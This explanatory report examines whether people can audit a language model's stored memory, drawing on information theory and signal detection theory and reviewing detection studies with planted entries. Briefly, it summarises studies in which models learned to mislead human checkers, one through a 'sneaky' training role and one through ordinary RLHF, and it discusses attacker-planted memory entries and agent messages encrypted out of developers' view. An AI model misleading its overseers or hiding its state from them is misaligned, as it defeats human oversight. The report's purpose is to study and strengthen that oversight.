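# Measuring whether people can audit a language model's memory: detection, reconstruction and behaviour-prediction tests

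## Text memory, vector memory and what an auditor does with them

A large language model produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, based on the text already in front of it. Its context window is the amount of text it can take in at once. When a conversation ends or outgrows that window, the model keeps nothing of it unless the software around the model stores something and feeds it back later. This stored information is the system's memory. Memory lets an assistant act on a preference that a user mentioned months ago, and lets an agent (a model that uses tools to work through a long task) avoid searching the same folder twice.

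The people who oversee such a system can also inspect its memory. A stored entry may contain private information, an error or an instruction planted by an attacker, and it can influence the model long after the conversation that produced it. The auditor is the person who judges what a memory holds. Some experiments instead use a second language model, called a model auditor, and results for one kind of auditor may not hold for the other.

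The survey *Memory in the Age of AI Agents* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) sorts memory by how it is stored. Token-level memory consists of discrete units that a person can open and edit from outside the model. Parametric memory sits in the model's weights, or in extra weights attached to them. The survey defines latent memory as memory "carried implicitly in the model's internal representations", such as key-value caches, activations, hidden states and latent embeddings. Most of what an auditor meets can be described more plainly as text memory or vector memory. Text memory means notes, summaries or logs in ordinary language that a system stores and later reads back. Vector memory means stored numbers that a model uses without turning them into words, and it corresponds closely to the survey's latent memory. Weights are a different problem because a fact learned in training leaves no separate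 entry to open.

### One fact in four forms

If a user tells an assistant about an allergy to penicillin, the simplest memory system saves a note that says "The user is allergic to penicillin." The UK AI Security Institute's *Compaction* describes an option of this kind in Inspect, the institute's testing toolkit. The model saves important points to files before the software trims the conversation. Anyone who opens the file can read, correct or delete the note.

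A summary is text memory too. Anthropic's service for long conversations replaces older turns with a summary in plain language. Anthropic's *Compaction* gives the default prompt, an instruction to write down "anything that would be helpful" for continuing the task. An auditor can read the whole summary, but the model may well have left out the allergy if it wrote the summary in the middle of a long coding job.

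Many systems use retrieval embeddings to find the right note in a store of thousands. A separate model converts each note into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. When the user asks about antibiotics for a sore throat, the software converts the question into a vector too and fetches the notes whose vectors are closest, usually measured by the cosine of the angle between them. An auditor who opens an embedding sees a long row of decimals, and no single one stands for "penicillin." Often, though, the system stores the note's text alongside its vector and gives the model the text. The embedding is then only an index, so Hu and colleagues classify notes with vector indexes as token-level memory.

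The auditor's position changes once the model stops receiving the sentence. Fallahpour, Idehpour and colleagues (2026), in *MEMORILLA*, describe a system that stores one embedding per chunk of text and never needs to put the text itself into the model's context. For each question, a trained module reads across all the stored embeddings and produces 16 soft tokens. A language model normally begins by looking up each token of its input in a table, which supplies one vector per token, the word embedding. A soft token is a vector of the same length that the software inserts into that sequence without any lookup. Feng, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *ElasticMem*, write the combined input as

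$$X = [E(x_1), \dots, E(x_T), z_1, \dots, z_B]$$

where the $E(x_i)$ are the embeddings of $T$ ordinary tokens and the $z_j$ are $B$ soft tokens. The model processes both kinds in the same way. But $z_1$ need not equal, or even lie near, the embedding of any word in the vocabulary, so running the table backwards has no guaranteed answer.

Someone who opens MEMORILLA's 16 soft tokens sees a grid of numbers. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of agents that exchange vectors instead of written messages, gives 4,096 or more numbers as the typical size of a model's internal vector. At 4,096 numbers per token, the grid has 65,536 entries. The allergy may be spread across all of them, mixed with other stored information relevant to the question, and a different question would produce a different grid.

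Fallahpour and colleagues score the memory module only on the answer that the main model then produces, and the first stage of training asks for a paraphrase of the source passage, so training does not specifically push the numbers in the grid to resemble the passage's wording. On questions about long stories, scored by ROUGE-L (a measure of word overlap with a reference answer), MEMORILLA beat ordinary text retrieval by 7.02 points on "how" questions and 4.91 on "why" questions, but lost by 3.45 on "who" questions. They suggest that compression keeps overall structure and drops exact names, though they add that answer length and the frequency of names also vary with question type. If they are right, a vector might retain "some drug allergy" and lose "penicillin", and nobody could tell by looking at the grid.

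For each chunk, ElasticMem stores a retrieval key and a sequence of hidden states, each the output of one layer of the model for one token. When the system retrieves a chunk, a learned policy assigns it a budget between zero and a fixed maximum, and another component converts that many hidden states into soft tokens. The memory bank also holds the original text of every chunk, so an auditor could read the penicillin note there and learn what went into the vectors. The auditor still couldn't tell from the text how much of the note reached the model, because a chunk with a budget of zero contributes no soft tokens and the model answers as though the note did not exist.

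As a language model processes text, it computes two vectors for each token at every layer: a key, which determines how strongly later tokens draw on that token, and a value, which is the content they draw. The key-value cache stores these vectors so that the model does not have to reprocess the text, and a system that keeps the cache for later use is using it as memory. A ten-token sentence about penicillin produces 720 vectors in a model with 36 layers.

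Caches grow quickly, so engineers compress them. Scissorhands, one of several methods that Hu and colleagues describe, drops tokens according to their attention scores once the cache is full. The compressed cache contains arrays of numbers arranged by layer and position, with some positions missing. The entry at the position of "penicillin" doesn't reliably show where the allergy is stored. Each token's vectors include information from earlier tokens, so deleting that entry may leave traces of the allergy in later entries. Hu and colleagues warn that compressed states can be harder to interpret or verify than uncompressed caches.

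Builders accept these drawbacks because vector memory can be fast and accurate. With 512 documents on one graphics processor, MEMORILLA took 0.74 seconds to answer, against 19.9 seconds when the model read every document as text. On FactKG, a test of checking claims against a knowledge base, it scored 84.33% against 80.43%.

### OpenAI's compaction item

A record can be unreadable without being a vector. OpenAI's developer API compacts long conversations, replacing them with shorter output that includes an encrypted item, which carries earlier state and reasoning into the next run. OpenAI's *Compaction* describes the item as "opaque and not intended to be human-interpretable".

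*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026), an OpenAI engineering post, reports that the company's coding agent originally replaced the conversation with a readable summary written by the model, which became the new starting point. The current version returns an item whose encrypted content, Bolin writes, preserves the model's "latent understanding" of the conversation.

OpenAI's *Compact conversation* gives an example in which the compacted result keeps the user's request, for a web page about a dog-petting café, word for word. The result omits the assistant's reply, and the user's message is followed by a single item containing a string that begins "gAAAAABpM0Yj". If a user had typed "I'm allergic to penicillin", a developer could therefore read those words in the result. If the agent had instead found the allergy in a medical file, or the model had inferred it, the only trace might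 be inside the string.

OpenAI's documentation does not establish that the item is vector memory, though Bolin's phrase could suggest it. OpenAI's newer copy of the guide refers to the item in passing as "the summary", which would fit ordinary text that has been encrypted. Neither phrase specifies a format.

Encryption hides a record only from people who lack the key. Bolin notes that OpenAI's servers can decrypt the encrypted reasoning that developers send back from earlier turns. An auditor with the key who decrypts a sentence about penicillin can read it immediately, but one who decrypts a vector still needs another tool to interpret it.

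Some cases are clearly encryption of text. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Codex now encrypts instructions between AI agents*, the session history of OpenAI's coding agent now shows an unreadable string where developers could once read the task a main agent gives a subordinate one. Someone filed a bug report asking OpenAI to also keep a readable copy, which makes sense only because the instructions exist as words. Anthropic also encrypts the written reasoning of its recent models so that a shared or leaked transcript does not expose it.

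An auditor can sometimes read the conversation that a sealed item came from instead of the item itself. According to UK AISI, compaction in Inspect affects only the input that the model receives, and the agent keeps the full message history. Like the original text in ElasticMem's bank, this history is evidence of what went into the item, but the item may have dropped or distorted the allergy.

### Readers

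Auditors need a reader to interpret vectors, meaning any tool that turns a vector into words or into answers to questions. The simplest is a probe, which *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) defines as a freshly fitted linear decoder. To build one for allergies, a researcher collects vectors from conversations with and without an allergy and fits a weight for each number in the vector. The probe then scores a new vector by adding up its weighted numbers, but it can answer only the question it was fitted for. A question-answering reader, or activation oracle, is a language model that takes a vector as part of its input and answers questions about it, so an auditor can ask about drug allergies without fitting anything new. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) describes a vector without being given a question. It is a pair of models, which *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural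 Language Autoencoders* (2026) names the activation verbalizer and the activation reconstructor. The verbalizer writes a free-form description of the vector, the reconstructor turns that description back into a vector, and the closeness of the copy to the original is the training signal. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes the English text as replacing the compressed numerical code in a standard autoencoder.

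Researchers have tested these readers mostly on activations. An activation is the vector a model computes at one layer and one position as it processes text. It disappears afterwards unless a system stores it, as ElasticMem does with its hidden states. Soft tokens and pruned caches come from different computations, so a reader's success on activations is weak evidence that it can read them, and researchers still need to test it on the stored object itself.

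A description in words may also be incomplete. According to Liu, a single token can convey at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state has a raw capacity of more than 40,000. A description of a hundred tokens could therefore carry at most about 1,700 bits. A model may store far less in the vector than its raw capacity allows, but the gap is large enough that the vector could easily include an allergy that the description omits.

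Readers also produce unsupported claims. Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that during standard NLA training the descriptions become more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also include more unsupported details. So when an auditor of a vector memory reports a penicillin allergy, the vector may contain one, or the reader may have generated a plausible medical detail. When the auditor reports no allergy, the vector may never have held the fact, the reader may have left it out, or the auditor may have missed it. A test of vector memory always measures the memory, the reader and the auditor together, so a better reader can raise the score without any change to the stored numbers.

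### Three tests of one assumption

Researchers have three main ways to measure what an auditor learns from a memory. In a detection test, experimenters plant content so that they know the right answer. They add the penicillin entry to some memories and leave it out of others, then compare the hit rate (the share of planted items that the auditor flags) with the false-alarm rate (the share of clean items that the auditor flags).

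A reconstruction test measures how closely the auditor or the reader can rebuild the stored original or the vector itself. If the memory records a penicillin allergy, "penicillin" would score higher than "a drug allergy". Embedding inversion, which recovers a text from its retrieval embedding, is one such test. In a behaviour-prediction test, the auditor forecasts what the model will do, such as whether it will suggest amoxicillin, a type of penicillin. The accuracy of these forecasts is the model's simulatability.

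Designers of memory systems often assume that text is legible and vectors are not. Hu and colleagues describe token-level memory as typically transparent and easy to interpret, and recommend it for legal and other high-stakes work where decisions must be traceable to their source. They also say that the low readability of latent memory protects privacy. A drug allergy is both high-stakes and sensitive, so their survey gives reasons to store it in either form. Feng and colleagues also call text memory interpretable, and Liu contrasts messages that people can read immediately with vectors that require extra tools.

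These descriptions of a format hold well enough for a single note that someone already has open. But a hospital's assistant might keep forty thousand notes, many of them out of date, and an auditor with one afternoon could miss the line about penicillin even though it is in plain English. It is still unclear how much a person can learn from vectors with a good tool for reading them. If they can learn a great deal, both the privacy argument for vector memory and the complaint that nobody can inspect it become weaker.

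## What a legibility score can mean

A note about a penicillin allergy and a grid of 65,536 numbers may hold the same fact, yet an overseer might be able to check only the note. Comparing them fairly requires a measure that applies to both. One candidate is mutual information, from Shannon's information theory, which measures how much seeing X reduces uncertainty about Y for an observer with unlimited computing power. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because an observer with unlimited computing power could break the code, but they are useless to anyone who can't. By Shannon's measure, a plain note, an encrypted note and a grid of numbers could all get the same score, even if an overseer could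 read only the plain note.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with a restricted one. They start from a predictive family $\mathcal{V}$, the set of forecasting methods open to that observer. Each method $f$ takes either a memory $x$ or nothing at all (written $\varnothing$) and returns a probability for every possible answer $y$. The penalty for a forecast is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true answer, and the observer's remaining uncertainty is the average penalty under the best method in the family:

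$$H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X) = \inf_{f \in \mathcal{V}} \mathbb{E}\left[-\log f[x](y)\right]$$

With logarithms to base 2 the unit is the bit. A forecast of 50% for the true answer costs 1 bit, and a forecast of 100% costs nothing. Usable information is the drop in uncertainty once the observer sees the memory:

$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

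Suppose an experimenter prepares a batch of memories, half of which record a penicillin allergy, and asks an auditor for the probability that each memory records it. An auditor who can't tell the memories apart can do no better than to answer 50% for each one.

| What the auditor has | Best forecast | Uncertainty left | Usable information |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 1 bit | – |
| The note in plain English | 100% for the right answer | 0 bits | 1 bit |
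| The raw numbers | 50% | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The numbers and a reader that is right 90% of the time | 90% for the reader's answer | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |

The figure of 0.53 bits assumes that the auditor knows how reliable the reader is. An auditor who believes the same reader is 99% reliable is penalised heavily for each of its errors and ends up with 0.32 bits. Because the definition uses the best method in the family, it describes what a person could achieve with this reader, whereas an experiment measures how well particular people did.

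Xu and colleagues also require that the family include the option of ignoring the memory. This condition, which they call optional ignorance, guarantees that usable information never falls below zero. Real auditors don't always take that option. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) points out that even in theory, the score for a single item can be negative when the predictor would have done better without the input. A plausible but wrong description of a vector could make the score negative for a whole group of auditors.

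The reader's half a bit is consistent with Shannon's data processing inequality, which states that no computation $t$ can increase mutual information, so $I(t(X);Y) \le I(X;Y)$. A description of a vector therefore reveals no more about the allergy than the vector does, as long as the reader learned about this user only from the vector. But the inequality concerns the unlimited observer. Xu and colleagues use decryption to show how usable information differs. The ciphertext and the plain text hold the same information, but a person can predict far more from the plain text. A reader similarly makes a vector's content easier for the auditor to use, though it may drop or garble some of it.

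A score of zero for the raw numbers is weak evidence that the fact is missing. *Usable Information and Evolution of Optimal Representations During Training* (2020) proves that usable information is only a lower bound on mutual information. The score also depends heavily on which readers the experimenter allows. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) describes a vector that encodes a fact so nonlinearly that a linear probe can extract little of the information, even though the total is high.

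If the reader or the auditor has also seen the conversation, the score may reflect facts learned there. Subtracting a baseline corrects for this. *Conditional probing* (2021) trains one probe on a baseline plus the vector being studied and a second on the same baseline with zeros in place of the vector, then takes the difference in performance. In an audit, the baseline would be the transcript, and the difference would be the uplift, or how much better the auditor does than one who reads only the transcript.

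### Skill, tools and time

The same memory can earn very different scores from different auditors. The hospital assistant has forty thousand notes, one of which may mention penicillin. An auditor with time to read four thousand of them in random order has a 10% chance of reaching that note if it exists. Finding it settles the question, but failing to find it barely lowers the odds of an allergy, so the usable information is only about 0.05 bits. That is a tenth of what the auditor got from a vector with a reader that was 90% accurate. A search box would bring the score for the same notes back to nearly 1 bit.

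*Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight, lists poorly designed interfaces, too little presentation time, and inadequate attention, motivation or training among the obstacles to noticing a relevant cue. A report of a legibility score is incomplete unless it describes these conditions.

A more skilled auditor can also get a lower score. Xu and colleagues prove that enlarging the predictive family never raises the observer's uncertainty, with or without the memory. Usable information is the difference between those two uncertainties, so it can rise or fall. Suppose the transcript mentions a rash after a course of amoxicillin. A doctor might already be 90% sure of the allergy, leaving at most 0.47 bits to gain from the memory. A layperson who doesn't see what the rash suggests could gain the full bit. The doctor is the better auditor but shows the smaller gain, so a study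 should report the baseline score as well as the gain.

In *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) study models that monitor another model's written reasoning, rather than people who audit a stored memory, but their analysis carries over fairly well. They prove that a monitor can gain from the reasoning only if the reasoning carries information about the behaviour in question, and that information about the model's output does not guarantee a gain. They then bound a practical monitor's shortfall by two errors. The information gap is the monitor's failure to work out what the model will do, and the elicitation error is its failure to recognise the behaviour of interest once the output is known. An auditor who reads the allergy note and wrongly assumes that the assistant will heed it has an information gap. One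 who correctly predicts a prescription for amoxicillin, but doesn't know that amoxicillin is a penicillin, makes an elicitation error, which a better reader of vectors would not fix.

Usable information is also hard to measure with people. Xu and colleagues prove a limit on how far an estimate from a sample can be from the true value. For an auditor whose forecasts stay between 1% and 99%, a test on 200 memories gives a margin of at least 2.3 bits at 90% confidence, in a task where the true value can be at most 1 bit. Reducing the margin to 0.1 bits would take more than 100,000 memories. This is a worst-case bound, and ordinary confidence intervals would be much narrower, but it was clearly designed for machine predictors with large datasets. In most experiments with human auditors, the auditors have the simpler task of judging whether a memory contains something that should not be there.

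### Hits, false alarms and the criterion

Signal detection theory is the standard way to analyse such yes-or-no judgments. Psychologists developed it to study how people detect faint sounds and lights, and *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) applies it to people who look for inaccurate or unfair outputs from an AI system. The theory assumes that each memory seems suspicious to the auditor to some degree. Memories with planted content seem more suspicious on average, but their range of suspiciousness overlaps with that of memories without it. The auditor sets a threshold, called the criterion, and flags every memory that seems more suspicious than that.

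Two numbers fully describe the result: the hit rate $H$ and the false-alarm rate $F$. A lower criterion raises both. The auditor's sensitivity, or ability to tell planted from clean, is the distance between the averages of the two ranges, measured in standard deviations:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F)$$

The function $z$ converts a proportion into a position on the normal (bell-shaped) curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. A $d'$ of 0 means that the auditor cannot tell the difference at all. The position of the criterion is

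$$c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\left[z(H) + z(F)\right]$$

which is 0 for an auditor who leans neither way and negative for one who flags too readily.

Suppose Auditor A catches 80% of planted items and flags 20% of clean ones, while Auditor B catches 95% and flags 60%. B has the higher hit rate, but A is better at distinguishing planted items from clean ones. A's $d'$ is 0.84 + 0.84 = 1.68, and B's is 1.64 − 0.25 = 1.39. B catches more because B flags items more readily, with a criterion of −0.95 against A's 0. If A also flagged 60% of clean items, the theory predicts that A would catch 97% of planted ones.

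Percent correct depends partly on how readily a person answers "old", not just on how well they tell old items from new ones. Wixted (2026), in *Signal Detection Theory*, compares two imaginary people who try to recognise faces they have seen before. One has 84% hits and 16% false alarms, and the other has 98% hits and 50% false alarms. With equal numbers of old and new faces, they score 84% and 74% correct, although both have a $d'$ of about 2 and differ only in how readily they answer "old".

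This matters for comparing memory formats because the format alone could shift the criterion. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models audit restaurant recommendations, some with a planted error, and varied only the written account of how the recommendation came about. The auditors were models, and the material was not a stored memory. As the account grew more detailed, the hit rate stayed between 99% and 100% while the false-alarm rate rose from 39% to 60%. Accuracy fell from 80% to 70%, which could be mistaken for a loss of skill, but $d'$ did not fall. Because the hit rate was so close to the maximum, the estimates of $d'$ depend on a correction for extreme rates, so the rise in false alarms is the more reliable finding. Three of the five models accounted for most of that rise.

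Some of the false alarms occurred because the evidence didn't name the restaurant it described. When Chen and colleagues labelled each piece of evidence with its restaurant, false alarms under the most elaborate account fell by 21 to 32 points in those three models. People might also be needlessly suspicious of a memory full of notes like "bad reaction, avoid" that name neither the drug nor the patient, but nobody tested people on the restaurant items.

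Stanislaw and Todorov (1999), in *Calculation of signal detection theory measures*, explain that $d'$ is independent of the criterion only if both ranges follow normal curves with equal spread, and that this cannot be checked from yes-or-no answers. The experimenter can check it if auditors instead grade their suspicion on a scale. The experimenter can then treat each grade as a separate criterion, plot hits against false alarms, and measure the area under the curve, which runs from 0.5 for guessing to 1 for perfect separation.

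Perfect scores cause another problem, since $z$ has no finite value at 0% or 100%. One common fix counts a perfect score on $N$ items as half an error. An auditor who makes no mistakes on 10 planted and 10 clean memories then gets a $d'$ of 3.3, while one who makes no mistakes on 100 of each gets 5.2, so perfect or near-perfect scores shouldn't be compared between studies with different numbers of items. An experimenter can avoid the criterion by showing the auditor two memories at a time and asking which one contains the planted item. Percent correct is then a fair measure, though choosing the memory with the planted item is easier than saying what is wrong with it.

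### When planted items are rare

Experimenters often plant something in half of the memories, because that yields the most data per hour of an auditor's time. In a working system, the share of memories containing something harmful might be closer to one in a hundred, or 100 out of 10,000. Auditor A would flag 80 of those 100 and 1,980 (20%) of the 9,900 clean ones, so 80 of A's 2,060 flags, or about 4%, would be right. Auditor B would flag 95 harmful memories and 5,940 clean ones, so less than 2% of B's flags would be right.

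A's skill has not changed, and neither has $d'$. A flag from A still multiplies the odds that a memory is harmful by four, but those odds stay low when harmful memories are rare. Usable information, however, falls. If the overseer gets only a flag or no flag from A, each verdict provides 0.28 bits when half of the memories are harmful and about 0.01 bits when one in a hundred is. $d'$ measures how well the auditor can tell harmful memories from clean ones, while usable information measures how much the overseer learns from the auditor's verdicts on a particular stream of memories.

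*The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 1999) likewise concludes that when attacks on computer networks are rare, the false-alarm rate limits the performance of software that detects them. For half of A's flags to be right at a base rate of one in a hundred, with the hit rate still at 80%, its false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to 0.8%. That would require a $d'$ of about 3.2, nearly twice A's.

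A could also simply flag less. Landy, in *Signal Detection Theory*, derives the best criterion for an observer who knows the odds and the costs. The observer should flag an item when the evidence favours "planted" over "clean" by more than

$$\beta = \frac{P(\text{clean})}{P(\text{planted})} \times \frac{\text{cost of a false alarm}}{\text{cost of a miss}}$$

If one memory in a hundred is harmful and both kinds of error are equally bad, $\beta$ is 99, and an ideal auditor with A's sensitivity would flag so few memories that it would catch only 3% of the harmful ones. A's actual behaviour, 80% hits and 20% false alarms, is ideal only if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm. Landy's example of a task where misses are much worse is airport baggage screening, in which a false alarm annoys a passenger but a miss could let a bomb onto a plane. An overseer of a medical assistant might weigh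 misses that heavily, but an overseer who has to investigate 1,980 clean memories by hand might not.

The calculation takes hit and false-alarm rates measured when half the items were targets and applies them to a case where only one in a hundred is. The rates may not stay the same, because people set their threshold for reporting a target badly when targets are rare.

### Whether the model uses the content

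A high score on either scale means that an auditor can tell what a memory holds, but it doesn't show whether the model acts on it. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a review of how neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists talk about representation, separates four properties that an internal state may have: it carries information, the information is useful for the system's goals, the information is in a format that later stages can process, and those stages use it. A state can have the first three properties and still have no effect on behaviour.

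*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) found a clear case in language models, though it tested activations with linear probes rather than stored memories with human auditors. Six open-weight models and their further-trained versions read German texts and judged whether a person or an AI had written each one. Linear probes on the models' activations separated the two kinds of text well, with a median $d'$ of 1.35 for short chat messages, 2.66 for newspaper articles and 3.70 for textbook summaries. The $d'$ of the models' own answers was often near 0, and some values were well below it, including −1.01 for one version of Qwen3 8B on the newspaper articles. A biased criterion cannot produce a negative $d'$ of that size. The features that marked a text as AI-written were pushing the model's answer towards "human".

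An auditor using such a probe would have correctly reported that the activations distinguished human from AI texts, but would have been wrong to expect the model's answers to reflect that distinction. Simple word counts distinguished the texts as well as the probes did, or better, so much of what the probes picked up was already visible in the wording. When Laubrock fitted a probe to the newspaper articles and applied it to the chat messages, it sorted them the wrong way round in several models.

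Text memory can also be readable without affecting the model's behaviour. For example, the penicillin note in ElasticMem's bank is readable but never reaches the model. To find out whether a memory affects behaviour, someone has to change the memory and see whether the behaviour changes.

The measures also don't rank content by importance. For Baker and colleagues, usefulness depends on a task. The texture of a maze's walls is no use to a rat looking for food, but it might be to one looking for a place to climb out. In an audit, the task is the overseer's, and the experimenter has to build it into the test by choosing what to plant and what to ask. A memory might hold twenty independent yes-or-no facts, each worth 1 bit, where nineteen are about the user's tastes in food and music and the twentieth is whether the assistant should forward medical records to an outside address. An auditor who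 reads only the first nineteen recovers 95% of the information and one who reads only the twentieth recovers 5%, but most overseers would rather have the twentieth. Landy's formula can penalize a miss more for some items than for others, but somebody has to set those penalties before the test begins.

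## How well people find planted entries in text memory

People can read text memory directly, so a detection test is simple to run, but few researchers have published one with human auditors and an agent's stored memory. *From Attack Success to Attack Severity* (Zou, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest test. Its reviewers did not know which entries were planted, and nobody had asked them to look for planted entries. They would have kept 80.4% of the planted entries and 88.7% of the clean ones.

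The rest of the evidence is indirect. It comes from people who use an agent and have to judge what its memory holds, and from people who check other kinds of text for errors.

### Knowing what an agent has stored

In *MemoSync*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) had 132 people build two small web applications with a coding agent over four sessions. One group shared a plain text file that both they and the agent could edit. The second group's agent updated its memory automatically, and people saw only a summary of it. The third group used MemoSync, which proposes each new entry for the person to approve and shows which entries the agent is about to use. After each session, a questionnaire listed every stored entry and asked people to rate, from 1 to 5, how completely and accurately the agent remembered it.

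The agent had stored every listed entry in full, so the right answer was always 5. People with the text file could open the whole memory at any time, but they scored lowest, at 76.2%, compared with 87.1% for those with the automatic memory and 93.6% for those with guided review. The logs recorded an average of 8.7 checks per person in the text-file group over the four sessions, against 70.3 with guided review. Zhang and colleagues suggest that people lost track of the file as it grew.

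The score is seriously limited as a measure of detection because the questionnaire contained no false entries. A person who trusted the agent on every entry would have scored 100%. The score gives a hit rate without a false-alarm rate. Some of the difference between the groups could also be a difference in trust, because people who have just approved an entry have good reason to believe that the agent stored it.

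The questionnaire also asked whether each entry applied to the person generally, to one project or to one session. Trusting the agent did not help people answer this question. The combined score for content and scope was only 74.3% with guided review and 66.2% with the automatic memory, a difference that could be due to chance. An auditor who knows that a note exists may still be wrong about when the agent will apply it.

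Some people never reach the saved entries. Xu, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *What should AI forget?*, gave 15 people an assistant with 12 saved entries and asked them to deal with something they didn't want it to remember. Three found the page for managing memory, seven asked the assistant in the chat to forget, and two deleted the conversation. In a test with planted entries, someone who never opens the memory has a hit rate of zero, however readable the entries are.

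Asking an assistant what it remembers is a poor substitute for reading its stored entries. Seven of the 12 developers whom Zhang and colleagues interviewed had checked an agent's memory by asking it to repeat what it remembered, which gave them only the agent's own account. A fluent account can be misleading. In *Where the Evidence Lives* (2026), users of an AI companion rated its memory at or above the midpoint of the scale after a month, although two of its memory layers had never run the step that merges entries.

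Users have one advantage over an outside auditor because they took part in the conversations behind the notes, but their memory is also imperfect. In *The AI Memory Gap* (2025), 184 people tried to recall which ideas and texts they had produced with an AI's help and which without it, and they got some wrong. A user reading an agent's notes could similarly mistake one of the agent's suggestions for something they had said themselves.

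### Errors in fluent text

A simulation in which doctors checked AI-written replies to patients comes closer to a proper detection test, because the experimenters knew where the errors were. epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) summarises the study, in which 20 primary care physicians reviewed 18 messages with drafted replies. Four of the drafts contained a factual mistake or a potentially harmful omission. According to PCMed Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, the researchers counted an error as caught if the physician's edits dealt with it before the reply was "sent".

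Despite their expertise in the subject, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians let each faulty draft through, a hit rate of 25% to 35%. Medical Economics reports that all but one physician sent at least one faulty reply. Physicians sent between 35% and 45% of the faulty drafts without any edits, yet 75% of the physicians considered the drafts safe. We can't tell from the hit rate alone whether they failed to notice the errors or were reluctant to edit text that seemed good enough.

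Human review sometimes works much better. *For the record*, a review of voice technology in clinical documentation, cites a fall in clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8% when people checked notes produced by speech recognition. These errors may be easier to catch because a misheard word often makes no sense in context, while a false sentence from a language model reads like the sentences around it. The paper also warns that omissions are hard to find, because the reader has to notice that something is absent. For example, if a summary omits a patient's penicillin allergy, nothing in the text shows that it is missing.

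Errors are harder to catch when people have little time and when a model has learned to make its text convincing. *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), an OpenAI study, examined both with grade-school maths problems. The researchers trained a small model, the verifier, to judge whether a solution was correct. They rewarded a larger model for getting the verifier to accept correct solutions in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As the larger model's training went on, people checking its solutions in limited time became more accurate on the helpful ones and less accurate on the sneaky ones.

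Wen and colleagues (2024) later found, in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, that a model can learn to mislead without being assigned a sneaky role. They trained models with the common method of rewarding answers that human raters would approve of. After this training, the share of wrong answers accepted by people who had a few minutes per answer rose by 24.1 percentage points on questions about long passages and by 18.3 on programming tasks. Neither study used a stored memory, and a maths solution is easier to check than a note about a user, because the reader can redo the arithmetic. But both show that a hit rate applies only to the kind of errors tested. If an experimenter plants clumsy entries, auditors will score higher than they would on carefully written ones.

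### Rare targets

The physicians saw an error in 22% of the drafts. Harmful entries in a working memory are probably much rarer, and people miss rare items more often. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), people looked for tools in images cluttered with other objects. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one and 30% when one in a hundred did.

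Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, replied that many of these misses happened because people pressed the wrong key. After pressing "no" fifty times in a row, people start to press it before they have finished looking. When Fleck and Mitroff let people correct their last answer, most of the extra misses disappeared. Wolfe and colleagues (2007) responded with a study of simulated airport X-rays, in which people still missed targets much more often when they were rare. Sensitivity stayed about the same, but the criterion shifted, so people needed more evidence before reporting a target. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) found that people often missed some kinds of rare target in baggage even when they could correct their answers.

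This matters for any score from a test in which half of the memories contain a plant. Auditor A, who caught 80% of planted items and flagged 20% of clean ones, has a $d'$ of 1.68. If long stretches of clean notes made A cautious enough to flag only 5% of clean items, the hit rate would fall to about 52% with no loss of sensitivity. Nobody has measured how large this effect is for people who read an agent's memory, and it may differ from the effect for X-rays. An experimenter who wants to know how auditors will perform in ordinary use should therefore run at least one condition in which plants are rare.

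Wolfe and colleagues also found a partial remedy. Short blocks with frequent targets and full feedback helped people keep a good criterion for deciding whether a target was present, even after targets became rare again and feedback stopped. An overseer could similarly give auditors a practice set with many planted entries before each shift.

### Seeding errors to estimate what remains

Planted items can also show how much the auditors have missed. Harlan Mills, a software engineer at IBM, proposed this for programs in the early 1970s. The tester adds $S$ known errors to a program, and the reviewers then find $s$ of them along with $n$ real ones. If they find real errors at the same rate as seeded ones, the estimated total of real errors is

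$$\hat{N} = n \times \frac{S}{s}$$

Suppose an overseer adds 20 false entries to a copy of the hospital's notes, and the auditors find 15 of these and 6 genuine errors. If genuine errors are as easy to find as planted ones, the notes contained an estimated 6 × 20/15 = 8 genuine errors, so about two remain. The overseer should work on a copy because the assistant might act on a false entry in the live memory.

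The method depends on seeded errors being as easy to find as real ones. If the auditors in this example find genuine errors at half the rate of seeded ones, the true total is about 16, and ten remain instead of two. Seeded errors can also be harder to find than real ones, which makes the estimate too high. In *Is Mutation an Appropriate Tool for Testing Experiments?*, Andrews, Briand and Labiche (2005) compared kinds of faults in C programs and found that automated tests caught hand-seeded faults less often than real ones. The tests caught faults generated by small mechanical changes to the code at rates closer to those for real faults. The study used automated tests, not human readers, but it shows that experimenters can misjudge what a realistic error is.

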